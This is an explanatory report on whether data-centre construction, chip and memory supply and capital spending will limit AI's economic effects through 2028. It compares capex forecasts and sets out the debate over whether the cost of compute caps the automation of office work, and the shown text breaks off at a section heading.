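# Data-centre construction as a limit on AI's economic impact through 2028

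## How investment becomes AI work

Data-centre construction is one possible limit on how far artificial intelligence will change the economy by the end of 2028. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The leading AI models run in data centres, so the amount of work they can do for firms and households depends on how many machines are installed, connected and switched on. Companies are spending heavily to add more. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry's hardware.

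AI investment has to pass through several steps before it changes output or employment. The money buys land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Once technicians have installed and connected the equipment and chips, they supply computing power. AI models use that power to produce tokens, the small pieces of text in which they read and write. If the model is good enough, the tokens add up to completed tasks, which change how much firms produce and how many people they need. Investment can stall at any of these steps, and much of the disagreement about AI's economic effect through 2028 is about which steps will hold it up.

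### From money to computing power

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that own and run computing facilities on the largest scale. They lead the AI build-out.

Most data-centre spending goes on electronics. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a database of large sites that draws on satellite images and permits, put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt (GW) of server power. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for the building shell, electrical and mechanical equipment, construction labour and land. Size is given here in GW of IT power, the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment. Cooling and other loads bring the whole facility's draw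 to about 1.3 times that figure.

The hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each chip has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, a stack of fast memory that limits how many requests the chip can serve at once. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so coolant has to flow through metal plates on the chips. A company with an old server hall therefore can't simply fill it with AI chips. It has to buy the building and power supply separately, and these have their own delays.

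The finished site supplies computing power, or compute, which is the number of calculations its chips can perform in a given time. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same peak performance. The conversion is rough because peak arithmetic speed doesn't account for memory and real sites seldom run at full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

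Spending is a poor guide to how much compute it buys. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, so a constant budget buys more each year. Rising component prices can have the opposite effect. In July 2026 Amazon raised its planned capex for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory prices, Fortune (2026) reported. On that account, the extra $20 billion buys no additional computers.

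### From computing power to finished tasks

Companies use compute for training, in which a model learns patterns from a vast body of data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests or carries out tasks. Training a recent frontier model takes on the order of 10²⁶ calculations, and a chatbot's reply about 10¹⁴, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). One training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Developers use many times more compute than a single training run takes on experiments, dead ends and models that they never release.

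Chips do work for customers only when they run inference. A chip used for training throughout 2027 contributes only later, through a better model. Any estimate of the work that installed chips can do must therefore first subtract the share that developers keep for research.

Inference produces tokens, which are often parts of words and are the units providers bill by. The number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on the request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates this for Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model first processes the whole input in parallel, at a rate limited by the speed of the chips' arithmetic. It then generates the output one token at a time. At each step the chips must fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again, so memory speed becomes the limit. Operators ease this limit by serving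 hundreds of users in one batch, so that they share each fetch. With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per request, a 72-chip rack delivers about 400,000 output tokens a second. If the input grows to 128,000 tokens, the output of the same chips falls to about a fortieth.

AI agents typically have long inputs. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. It reads files, runs programs, reads the results and tries again, and its input at each step includes the accumulated history. So the use of AI most like a worker's job also uses up capacity fastest. Better software recovers some of that capacity. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, which raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2 without new chips.

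From there the arithmetic is easy to write down and hard to fill in:

*completed tasks = inference compute × tokens per unit of compute ÷ tokens per attempt × share of attempts that succeed*

Because the terms multiply, halving the tokens that a task needs increases the number of completed tasks as much as doubling the chips. A completed task has economic value only if it is useful to someone. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households diffusion, which includes both the number of users and how intensively each one uses it. Labour displacement means machines taking over tasks or jobs that people did before. A completed task may displace an hour of someone's work, let the same person produce more, or do something that nobody had bothered to do until it became cheap, but the token count is the same in all three cases.

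### The scarcest input

A binding constraint is the limit that sets the outcome at a given time: relaxing it raises output, while relaxing the others does not. Take an invented year in which a company has chips for 10 GW of IT power, finished buildings for 8 GW and electricity for 6 GW. (With cooling and other loads, the last figure means about 7.8 GW at the site boundary.) If every gigawatt in operation needs a gigawatt's worth of all three, then

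*running capacity = min(10, 8, 6) = 6 GW*

| Input | Available | Idle | Idle after 3 GW more electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 GW | 4 GW | 2 GW |
| Buildings | 8 GW | 2 GW | none |
| Electricity | 6 GW | none | 1 GW |

Adding more chips here would only increase the number in storage. Adding 3 GW of electricity would raise running capacity by only 2 GW, to 8 GW, because the buildings cannot hold any more running chips.

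At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion a gigawatt, the company has $120 billion tied up in idle chips. Epoch AI converts purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for facilities, which accounts for both the asset's limited life and the return investors require. The 4 GW of idle chips would therefore cost their owner nearly $29 billion a year, while the 2 GW of empty buildings, at $14 billion a gigawatt, would cost less than $4 billion. This gives builders good reason to have powered buildings ready before the chips arrive.

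The main bottleneck in expanding AI computing depends on the company and the time. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips it could not plug in, as TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reported. Microsoft lacked "warm shells", empty data-centre buildings with power at hand, so expensive chips sat idle. Yet at about the same time, by Epoch AI's account, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production worldwide.

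The assumption of fixed proportions is also too rigid. A calculator for a Stanford course applies the same minimum rule to chips, memory, energy and networks. Its makers call it a toy because the inputs affect one another and different workloads strain different inputs. Operators can also change the proportions somewhat. Leading chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year, so a company limited to 6 GW can still add compute by replacing old chips with new ones.

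### Spending and the installed stock

Capex is an annual flow of spending, but the amount of AI work done depends on the stock of chips in service. Suppose a company installs 2 GW of chips every year and each chip lasts five years. Its capacity grows fivefold on a flat budget, from 2 GW in the first year to 10 GW in the fifth, then levels off because new chips only replace retired ones. If the company stopped buying chips in the sixth year, it would still have 8 GW running.

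Real lifetimes are close to this for chips and much longer for buildings. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave lifetimes of five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear, and more than 30 years for data centres. A data centre that opens in 2028 will probably house several generations of chips that nobody has designed yet.

Jassy also said that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, depending on the component, and that it expects much of its 2026 capex to earn revenue in 2027 and 2028. Construction times are consistent with this delay. Sites in Epoch AI's database take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, though some of the dates are projections. Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the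 network takes 150 days after the roof is on.

The financing gap is the part of planned investment that builders cannot cover from their own cash flow and must finance from other sources. Philip Lane of the ECB, the euro area's central bank, argued in March 2026 that because the upfront outlays are so large, access to finance will influence how fast AI spreads.

The delay before chips enter service matters more when growth is fast, because recent orders make up a large share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares the compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 with what was probably running. If chips take one quarter to enter service, a fifth of the compute sold was not yet running, and if they take two quarters, two-fifths was not. Much of the capacity usable in 2028 therefore depends on land purchases, power contracts and construction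 starts in 2026 and 2027. Money that companies spend on new sites late in 2028 will count in that year's investment statistics but add almost nothing to the AI work done that year.

### Construction and use as separate economic effects

The build-out affects the economy first through construction and later through use of the finished capacity. Builders hire electricians, order transformers and pay for chips, and this investment counts in GDP even if no one ever uses the finished site. Higher productivity, new services and displaced labour begin only when the capacity is running and firms have work for it. In July 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged that the demand effects of the investment were already large and observable. It considered the supply effects of using the capacity possibly more consequential, but uncertain in scale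 and timing.

Even the construction effect is smaller than the spending suggests in a country that imports much of its hardware. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to US growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports, and that net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The offset varies considerably from quarter to quarter, so a single quarter is weak evidence of its usual size.

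The construction jobs are temporary. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion for construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. Most of those workers then leave, and the AI running on the campus's chips begins to affect other people's jobs.

The two effects can move in opposite directions. If investors pulled back in 2027, orders and construction would fall, but the chips already installed would keep running, perhaps at lower prices, and adoption might speed up. If grid connections ran late instead, chip purchases could keep investment figures high for a while, even with little additional AI work being done.

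People disagree about what will most limit AI's economic impact through 2028. Some expect it to be physical capacity, because firms want more AI than the available chips and powered buildings can deliver. Others expect it to be adoption, because companies need years to reorganise their work around AI, however many chips are running. A third group expects it to be investors' returns, because construction will continue only as long as AI revenue, or a believable promise of it, persuades shareholders and lenders to keep funding it.

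## How much capital the build-out needs through 2028

Published totals for the AI build-out range from $2.9 trillion to nearly $7 trillion, mostly because the estimates cover different years, companies and kinds of spending. Forecasters have also raised their estimates every few months, and much of the latest increases reflects higher component prices rather than more machines.

### Estimates of the whole build-out

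The $2.9 trillion figure comes from a July 2025 Morgan Stanley report, *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), and is a forecast of worldwide spending on data centres from 2025 through 2028. The bank projected how much data-centre capacity would open each year, then multiplied it by one cost per megawatt for the building and another for the chips and servers inside. Chips and servers came to $1.6 trillion, and everything else, including land, construction, cooling and networking equipment, came to $1.3 trillion. About $2.5 trillion of the total was for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud and company computing. All the companies in the S&P 500 together spent about $950 billion on capex in 2024, roughly what the bank expected to be spent on data centres alone in 2028. It expected the hyperscalers' own cash flow to cover about half of the total, leaving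 a financing gap of $1.5 trillion.

The $2.9 trillion total leaves out power plants and other power infrastructure, for which Morgan Stanley expected at least $300 billion more. Some later accounts mistakenly count this infrastructure in the total, including the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's overview, *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026).

Cleary Gottlieb also gives two larger totals. The consultancy McKinsey projects that data centres will require nearly $7 trillion of capital spending by 2030 to meet demand. The bank Goldman Sachs expects $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030, up from $4.5 trillion before companies reported first-quarter 2026 results. Unlike the other two estimates, McKinsey's is the cost of serving a projected demand, so actual spending could fall short of it if demand is lower than projected or builders can't keep up.

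Both totals run two years past 2028. One way to estimate the portion spent by the end of 2028 is to assume the same timing as in analysts' consensus forecasts for the hyperscalers. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, shows annual spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Spending over the six years totals $5.8 trillion, of which $3.5 trillion, or 60%, falls before the end of 2028. The same share of Goldman's total would be about $3.2 trillion.

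### Forecasts for the largest companies

Forecasts for named companies are easier to check, because the companies publish their spending and plans. By August 2026 Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in the year, Google $195–205 billion, Meta $130–145 billion and Microsoft $190 billion, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026), a Chinese news report. These plans total $735–760 billion, so forecasters who count the same companies have little room to disagree about 2026. Most of the uncertainty is about 2027 and 2028.

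In October 2026, TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taiwan, forecast that capital spending by nine companies would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and then rise another 60% to about $1.53 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* lists the companies as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu from China.

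The rating agency Moody's follows six companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. It forecast that their combined capital spending would be about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in August in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*.

Morgan Stanley's estimates of spending in 2027 cover different groups of companies. The bank's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* gives about $1.2 trillion for the five largest US technology companies. In October the bank estimated $1.58 trillion for hyperscalers and AI cloud providers, including leases, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*. In November it published a figure of $1.64 trillion. The headline of Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend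 $1.6 Trillion* attributes that sum to four companies, but the article itself attributes it to eight.

| Forecast | Who is counted | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, August 2026 | 6 US companies | $785bn | nearly $1tr | – |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | 5 largest US technology companies | nearly $800bn | $1.2tr | $1.4tr |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | 5 US and 4 Chinese companies | $957bn | $1.53tr | – |
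| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | hyperscalers and AI cloud providers, with leases | $980bn | $1.58tr | $1.81tr |
| Morgan Stanley, November 2026 | 8 companies | – | $1.64tr | $1.76tr |

### What each figure leaves in or out

Leases account for some of the gap between the lower and higher rows. Signing a long lease on a data centre is close to borrowing money to buy it, but the lease does not appear as capex in the cash-flow statement or in management's announced spending plan. Morgan Stanley therefore adds leases back, putting them at $195 billion in 2027 and $246 billion in 2028, according to a Chinese report by 张, *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*. Oracle has the largest share in 2027, $57 billion, followed by Microsoft with $45 billion.

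Morgan Stanley's October figure for 2027 is $1.58 trillion, or about $1.39 trillion without leases, so its closeness to TrendForce's $1.53 trillion is partly coincidence. TrendForce counts four Chinese companies, while Morgan Stanley instead counts SpaceX, which builds AI data centres, and the companies that rent out AI chips.

Reported commitments, meaning contracts that companies have signed but not yet paid, are larger still. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Amazon have promised $1.1 trillion for data-centre leases that haven't begun. Together with the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, they have also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of other things, such as chips. Adding these sums to the capex forecasts would count some spending twice, because payments for chips delivered under these contracts are recorded as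 capex.

Company capex is in one respect broader than the data-centre estimates, because it includes every long-lived asset a company buys. Amazon's capex, for example, includes warehouses along with servers. Morgan Stanley's $2.9 trillion estimate includes only data centres, though it covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

Patkar and colleagues also assigned the cost of a data centre to the year it opens, while acknowledging that builders spend some of the money earlier. Companies report spending as it happens, so their capex for 2028 will include deposits, land and half-built sites for data centres opening in 2029 and 2030, which the bank's total through 2028 excludes.

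### Nine companies against the world

With these differences in mind, it is possible to see how fast the 2025 estimate aged. If $957 billion is 106% more than the nine companies spent in 2025, they spent about $465 billion that year (957 ÷ 2.06). Adding TrendForce's forecasts for the next two years gives

*465 + 957 + 1,531 = 2,953, or about $2.95 trillion*

Nine companies would thus spend in three years about what Morgan Stanley had expected the whole world to spend in four. TrendForce's sum is too low in that it leaves out 2028, the leases and every smaller builder, but it is also inflated by warehouses and advance payments for later sites.

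The individual years help to judge how much this matters.

| Year | World data centres (Morgan Stanley, July 2025) | Nine companies (TrendForce, October 2026) | Hyperscalers and AI clouds, with leases (Morgan Stanley, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $493bn | $465bn (implied) | – |
| 2026 | $664bn | $957bn | $980bn |
| 2027 | $813bn | $1,531bn | $1,580bn |
| 2028 | $920bn | – | $1,810bn |

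The first two measures were only $28 billion apart in 2025. By 2027 the gap is over $700 billion, and the measure that was smaller is now larger. Advance payments do grow when spending rises fast, but differences in scope alone cannot have grown that much. Most of the gap must reflect a real change in expectations. Morgan Stanley's own forecast moved just as far. Its total for 2026 through 2028 rose from $2.4 trillion worldwide in its 2025 report to $4.4 trillion for a narrower set of builders in its October 2026 report.

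### How much of the increase is price

A higher capex figure can mean more machines, more expensive machines or earlier payment. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in the nine companies' spending in 2027 from 50% to 60%. According to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026), the main reasons are that TrendForce expects complete servers to cost more, shortages have raised component quotes, and some suppliers now want customers to pay in advance to secure parts. None of these adds servers, and prepayment brings spending forward without raising the total.

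The same forecast allows a rough split of price and quantity. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by nearly 36% in 2027, while their total value goes from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. If the value per server stayed at its 2026 level, the extra shipments would give

*479 × 1.36 ≈ 651*

so quantity accounts for $172 billion of the growth. The other $269 billion, about 60%, comes from a rise of roughly 41% in the value of the average server. Some of that buys better machines, since customers are moving to the newest full racks from Nvidia and AMD, which do more calculations than the racks before them. The price of a given amount of computing power will therefore rise by less than 41%, and could even fall. But TrendForce puts the higher rack prices down to shortages and rising prices of key components, memory above all, so it would be wrong to read the whole increase as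 an upgrade.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts memory chips at 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe. If capex grows 50% that year, as TrendForce forecast at the time, then for every $100 the companies spend in 2026, spending on everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48, even though they are supposed to be opening data centres faster than ever. Memory would cost them around $900 billion, yet TrendForce's October forecast implies that all servers sold worldwide in 2027, including their memory, will be worth only about $1.1 trillion.

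Higher component prices also raise the companies' own spending plans, but by a smaller amount. They account for roughly $25 billion, or 13%, of Microsoft's $190 billion plan, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Amazon's plan includes $20 billion (9%) that it added mostly because of memory prices.

These price rises help explain why the 2025 estimate fell so far behind. Patkar and colleagues assumed that the cost of AI hardware would fall from $19.2 million a megawatt in 2024 to $13.7 million in 2028. But in July 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its 2027 and 2028 capital-spending forecasts for Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX by 9–10%. The main reasons included a rise of about 20% in GPU costs and longer construction times, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*.

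### From dollars to gigawatts

How much physical capacity a capital forecast implies depends heavily on the assumed cost per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Information. Epoch AI's typical figure is $44 billion per GW of IT power. The 2025 Morgan Stanley report used about $28.5 billion for an AI site in the United States, with $12 billion for the building and an average of $16.5 billion for hardware. Cleary Gottlieb gives a range of $21–31 billion, including servers.

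At each of these costs, TrendForce's $1.53 trillion for 2027 would pay for a different amount of capacity.

| Cost per GW | Capacity that $1.53 trillion would buy |
|---|---|
| $50bn (Huang) | 31 GW |
| $44bn (Epoch AI) | 35 GW |
| $28.5bn (Morgan Stanley, 2025) | 54 GW |
| $21bn (Cleary Gottlieb, low end) | 73 GW |

These figures are upper limits, because the nine companies will also buy ordinary servers, warehouses and new chips for old buildings. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Epoch AI's $44 billion falls to about $34 billion if one counts the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

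The low figures still look out of date. Morgan Stanley's assumed that hardware costs would fall, but they have since risen. Huang has an interest in a high number, since most of the money would go to his company. His "as much as" makes the figure an upper limit, though costs may eventually exceed it. 张 reports that Morgan Stanley expects a coming Nvidia platform, Feynman, to bring in more than $50 billion of revenue per gigawatt, not counting the cost of the building.

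Morgan Stanley's newer forecasts give a rough check. The bank expects computing capacity to grow from about 30 GW in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2028, according to 钛媒体, which also reported the spending forecasts for the five companies. If all 90 GW of new capacity belongs to those companies, and they spend $3.4 trillion from 2026 through 2028, each gigawatt costs about $38 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because the $3.4 trillion excludes the capacity the companies will lease. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, TrendForce's 2027 total would buy 31 to 40 GW.

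A similar comparison shows that only part of the growth in the 2028 spending forecasts comes from additional physical capacity. 金融界's *美股AI板块遭抛售后迎来抄底良机？* (2026) reported Morgan Stanley's November 2026 estimate that about 5 GW of IT capacity planned for 2028 in the United States, about a tenth of the world's planned capacity for that year, would slip to 2029. These figures imply that builders had planned to open about 50 GW worldwide in 2028. Dividing the hardware budgets in the bank's 2025 report by its hardware costs per megawatt gives about 40 GW for the same year. Planned capacity therefore rose by about a quarter, while the spending forecast nearly doubled, from $920 billion to $1.81 trillion. If the 2025 figure referred to the power of whole facilities, the increase in IT capacity would be closer to 60%, which is still less than the increase in spending.

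Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of what the money buys. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the cost per calculation can fall even as the cost per gigawatt rises.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 have repeatedly been too low. TrendForce's are the easiest to follow because the firm publishes a new one every few months. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) was out of date a month later, when the firm issued *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025). TrendForce had raised its forecast again by February, in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), and has done so several times since.

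| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over $520bn | about 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | over $600bn | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over $710bn | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | about $830bn | 79% |
| October 2026 | 9 | over $957bn | 106% |

TrendForce added ByteDance to the group between February and May, so the dollar figures are not quite comparable. The growth rates, which more than quadrupled in twelve months, are a better guide.

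Other forecasters also had to raise their estimates. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, from the credit-research firm CreditSights, shows the firm's estimate of 2026 capex for the top five hyperscalers rising from about $600 billion in November 2025 to $620 billion in January 2026, then to $750 billion after the companies announced their plans for the year. The firm's earlier estimates for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were already well above consensus, but all three companies' figures were higher still. In November 2025, the Swiss bank UBS raised its forecast of worldwide AI capex in 2026 from $500 billion to $571 billion in *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*. Cleary Gottlieb's overview, published in September 2026, still quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would spend more than $525 billion in 2026, although the announced plans of only four of them already came to at least $735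 billion.

Morgan Stanley treats this as a regular pattern. Wall Street underestimated spending in four earlier computing cycles (PCs, the internet, mobile and cloud) by 38% on average, according to the October report that Lichtenberg describes. The bank makes that point while recommending Nvidia's shares, and its average rests on only four cases. The pattern is also hard to extend, because forecasters who lag behind a trend will be too low while spending accelerates and too high once it turns. A run of upward revisions is therefore little help in predicting when spending will turn. Since at least May 2026, some of the revisions have also come from higher prices, so a forecaster who got the number of servers right would still have underestimated spending in dollars.

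### Lower totals for 2030

In late 2026 some people began to suggest smaller sums. Stephanie Link of Hightower, an investment firm, told CNBC on 11 November that data-centre spending between then and 2030 might not reach the $7 trillion "we" had been projecting. "Maybe it's 3 to 4 trillion," she said (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

Her range is more pessimistic than it sounds. If TrendForce is right about 2027, its nine companies will spend about $1.5 trillion that year. That leaves $1.5–2.5 trillion for everyone in 2028–2030 combined, or $0.5–0.8 trillion a year. Spending would have to fall by roughly half or more after 2027 and stay down. Her tentative remark on television is weak evidence for such a sharp reversal, but it shows that a well-known investor now considers one possible.

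The consensus in Vanguard's chart is milder. Analysts expect hyperscaler spending to stop growing after 2027 but not to fall, and to total about $4.6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Long-range consensus forecasts have a poor record, as the revisions for 2026 show, so the flat line may reflect caution about distant years more than a considered view that the boom will level off. Morgan Stanley's November report also differs from Link's view. The bank expects some US sites to open a year late but has kept its total spending forecast. It expects new US capacity to fall by about 4% in 2028 and then rise by about 38% in 2029.

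For AI's economic impact through 2028, the timing of the spending matters more than the total to 2030. Builders pay long before capacity comes online, so much of the capacity that can affect jobs and output in 2028 could still arrive even if Link is right about 2030, as long as the spending cuts come after 2027.

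## The view that physical capacity will set the pace

If a shortage of chips and powered data centres is holding AI back, it should also raise AI's price. AI replaces a worker only where it costs less, and it may not stay cheaper if every company tries to automate at once. The argument became prominent in February 2026 as a reply to a piece of financial fiction.

### The dispute of February 2026

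CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, though the research firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off white-collar staff because AI can do their work, spend part of the savings on more AI, and then lay off more people. The people who lose good salaries buy less, so the companies that sell to them cut costs in the same way. CitriniResearch called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". One imagined company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall even though its AI budget quadruples.

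The loop depends on cheap compute. In the scenario, a coding agent costs little more than the electricity it uses, and an agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Yet the chipmaker TSMC is running at over 95% of capacity, and a leading maker of gas turbines has sold everything it can build until 2040. CitriniResearch didn't explain why AI stays so cheap when chips and power are so scarce.

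*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the memo spooked investors. Two days after the memo came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Flight argued that displacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more compute than people use now. Rapid automation would therefore raise the marginal cost of compute (the cost of one more unit). Where that cost exceeded the cost of labour, firms would keep their workers, "creating a natural economic boundary".

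Compute was only one of Flight's reasons for doubting that AI would cause a lasting slump. He also expected firms to adopt AI slowly, and he pointed out that if output rises, somebody must be buying it, since owners spend or invest their profits or governments tax them. For a lasting slump, he wrote, adoption would have to speed up, machines would have to replace nearly all labour, governments would have to do nothing, new investment would have to be negligible and compute would have to grow without limit. So even if he is wrong about compute, he could still be right that no such slump is coming.

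The dispute depends on how much compute an office job requires, and Flight gave no figure for that. The product manager's $180,000 salary is $15,000 a month, or 75 times the $200 that CitriniResearch's agent costs. The price of compute could therefore rise 75-fold before the manager became competitive. But if the job takes a hundred times more compute than $200 buys, the manager is already cheaper.

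### The case for rising compute needs

Flight (2026) returned to the subject on 30 April in *The Economics of Intelligence*, claiming that compute needs rise quadratically with task complexity, so that a task twice as complex needs four times the compute. He reasoned that a model produces each token by running a calculation over its whole context (the text it is working from), and that an agent's context keeps growing as it calls tools, backtracks and stores results. Newer models need fewer tokens for a given piece of reasoning, but people give them much longer tasks, which in Flight's view outweighs the saving. He concluded that AI would mostly complement workers, because replacing them outright would cost too much.

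Flight's example was Uber, whose chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, had used up the full-year AI budget within a few months, according to The Information. Flight dated that report to 14 April, 28.5% of the way through the year, which by his back-of-the-envelope sum implies spending at about 3.5 times the planned rate (1 ÷ 0.285). This is good evidence that a large company misjudged its AI bill, but it is little evidence about compute per task, because more people doing more tasks could account for the whole overrun. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber had urged its staff to use AI as much as possible and had even ranked engineers on leaderboards.

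In May Epoch AI made a separate case from hardware data. It estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to capacity. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tenfold growth is in tokens that providers actually processed, so they must have had the chips to do it. Smaller models, better software or previously idle chips presumably made up the difference. The figures don't measure how much demand went unmet.

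The squeeze on capacity in early 2026 came essentially from software development, a fairly small field. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that if a consumer use attracted hundreds of millions of daily users, the existing infrastructure could not support it at any price.

### How a shortage would choose which tasks to automate

The argument is easier to test when written out. Let *w* be the wage cost of having a person do a task, *c* the compute an AI system needs to complete it (counting failed attempts), and *p* the price of a unit of compute. A firm automates when

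*p × c < w*, or equivalently *p < w ÷ c*

The ratio *w ÷ c* is the most a firm would pay per unit of compute to automate that task. Capacity is fixed in the short run, so if firms want more compute than exists, its price rises and the tasks with the lowest ratios are no longer worth automating. The price stops rising when the remaining tasks need only as much compute as is available. A high wage therefore isn't enough to give a task priority, because the task may also need a lot of compute.

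This example uses made-up numbers for an imaginary economy with three kinds of task. Compute is measured in chip-hours, and one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

| Task | Wage cost | Chip-hours per task | Break-even price per chip-hour | Tasks a month | Chip-hours to automate them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's email | $6 | 0.5 | $12 | 20 million | 10 million |
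| Fix a software bug | $120 | 20 | $6 | 2 million | 40 million |
| Write a market study | $1,000 | 500 | $2 | 200,000 | 100 million |

Suppose owning and running a chip costs $1.50 an hour. At that price firms would automate everything, which would take 150 million chip-hours a month. If only 30 million are available, the price rises to $6. Firms automate all the emails, which takes 10 million chip-hours, and use the other 20 million to fix half the bugs. People still write all the market studies, although these are the best-paid tasks.

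The scarcity rent is what chip owners earn above their costs. Here it is $4.50 on each of 30 million chip-hours, or $135 million a month. Companies that use the chips to answer emails still save $3 per email, but those that use them to fix bugs save nothing, because 20 chip-hours at $6 cost as much as the programmer.

| Situation | Price per chip-hour | Emails automated | Bugs automated | Studies automated | Scarcity rent a month |
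|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million chip-hours | $6 | all | half | none | $135 million |
| 60 million chip-hours | $2 | all | all | a tenth | $30 million |
| 30 million chip-hours, each task needing half the compute | $4 | all | all | a tenth | $75 million |

Doubling the number of chips automates more work but cuts their owners' rent by more than three-quarters. Halving the compute per task has the same effect on automation but leaves the owners with more of the rent. In practice, who collects the rent depends on long contracts. An AI company that rented chips for three years at $2 an hour would keep the gain if the market price rose to $6, at least until the contract ended. Chip and memory makers can also take a share by charging more for the next batch.

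### How strong the brake is

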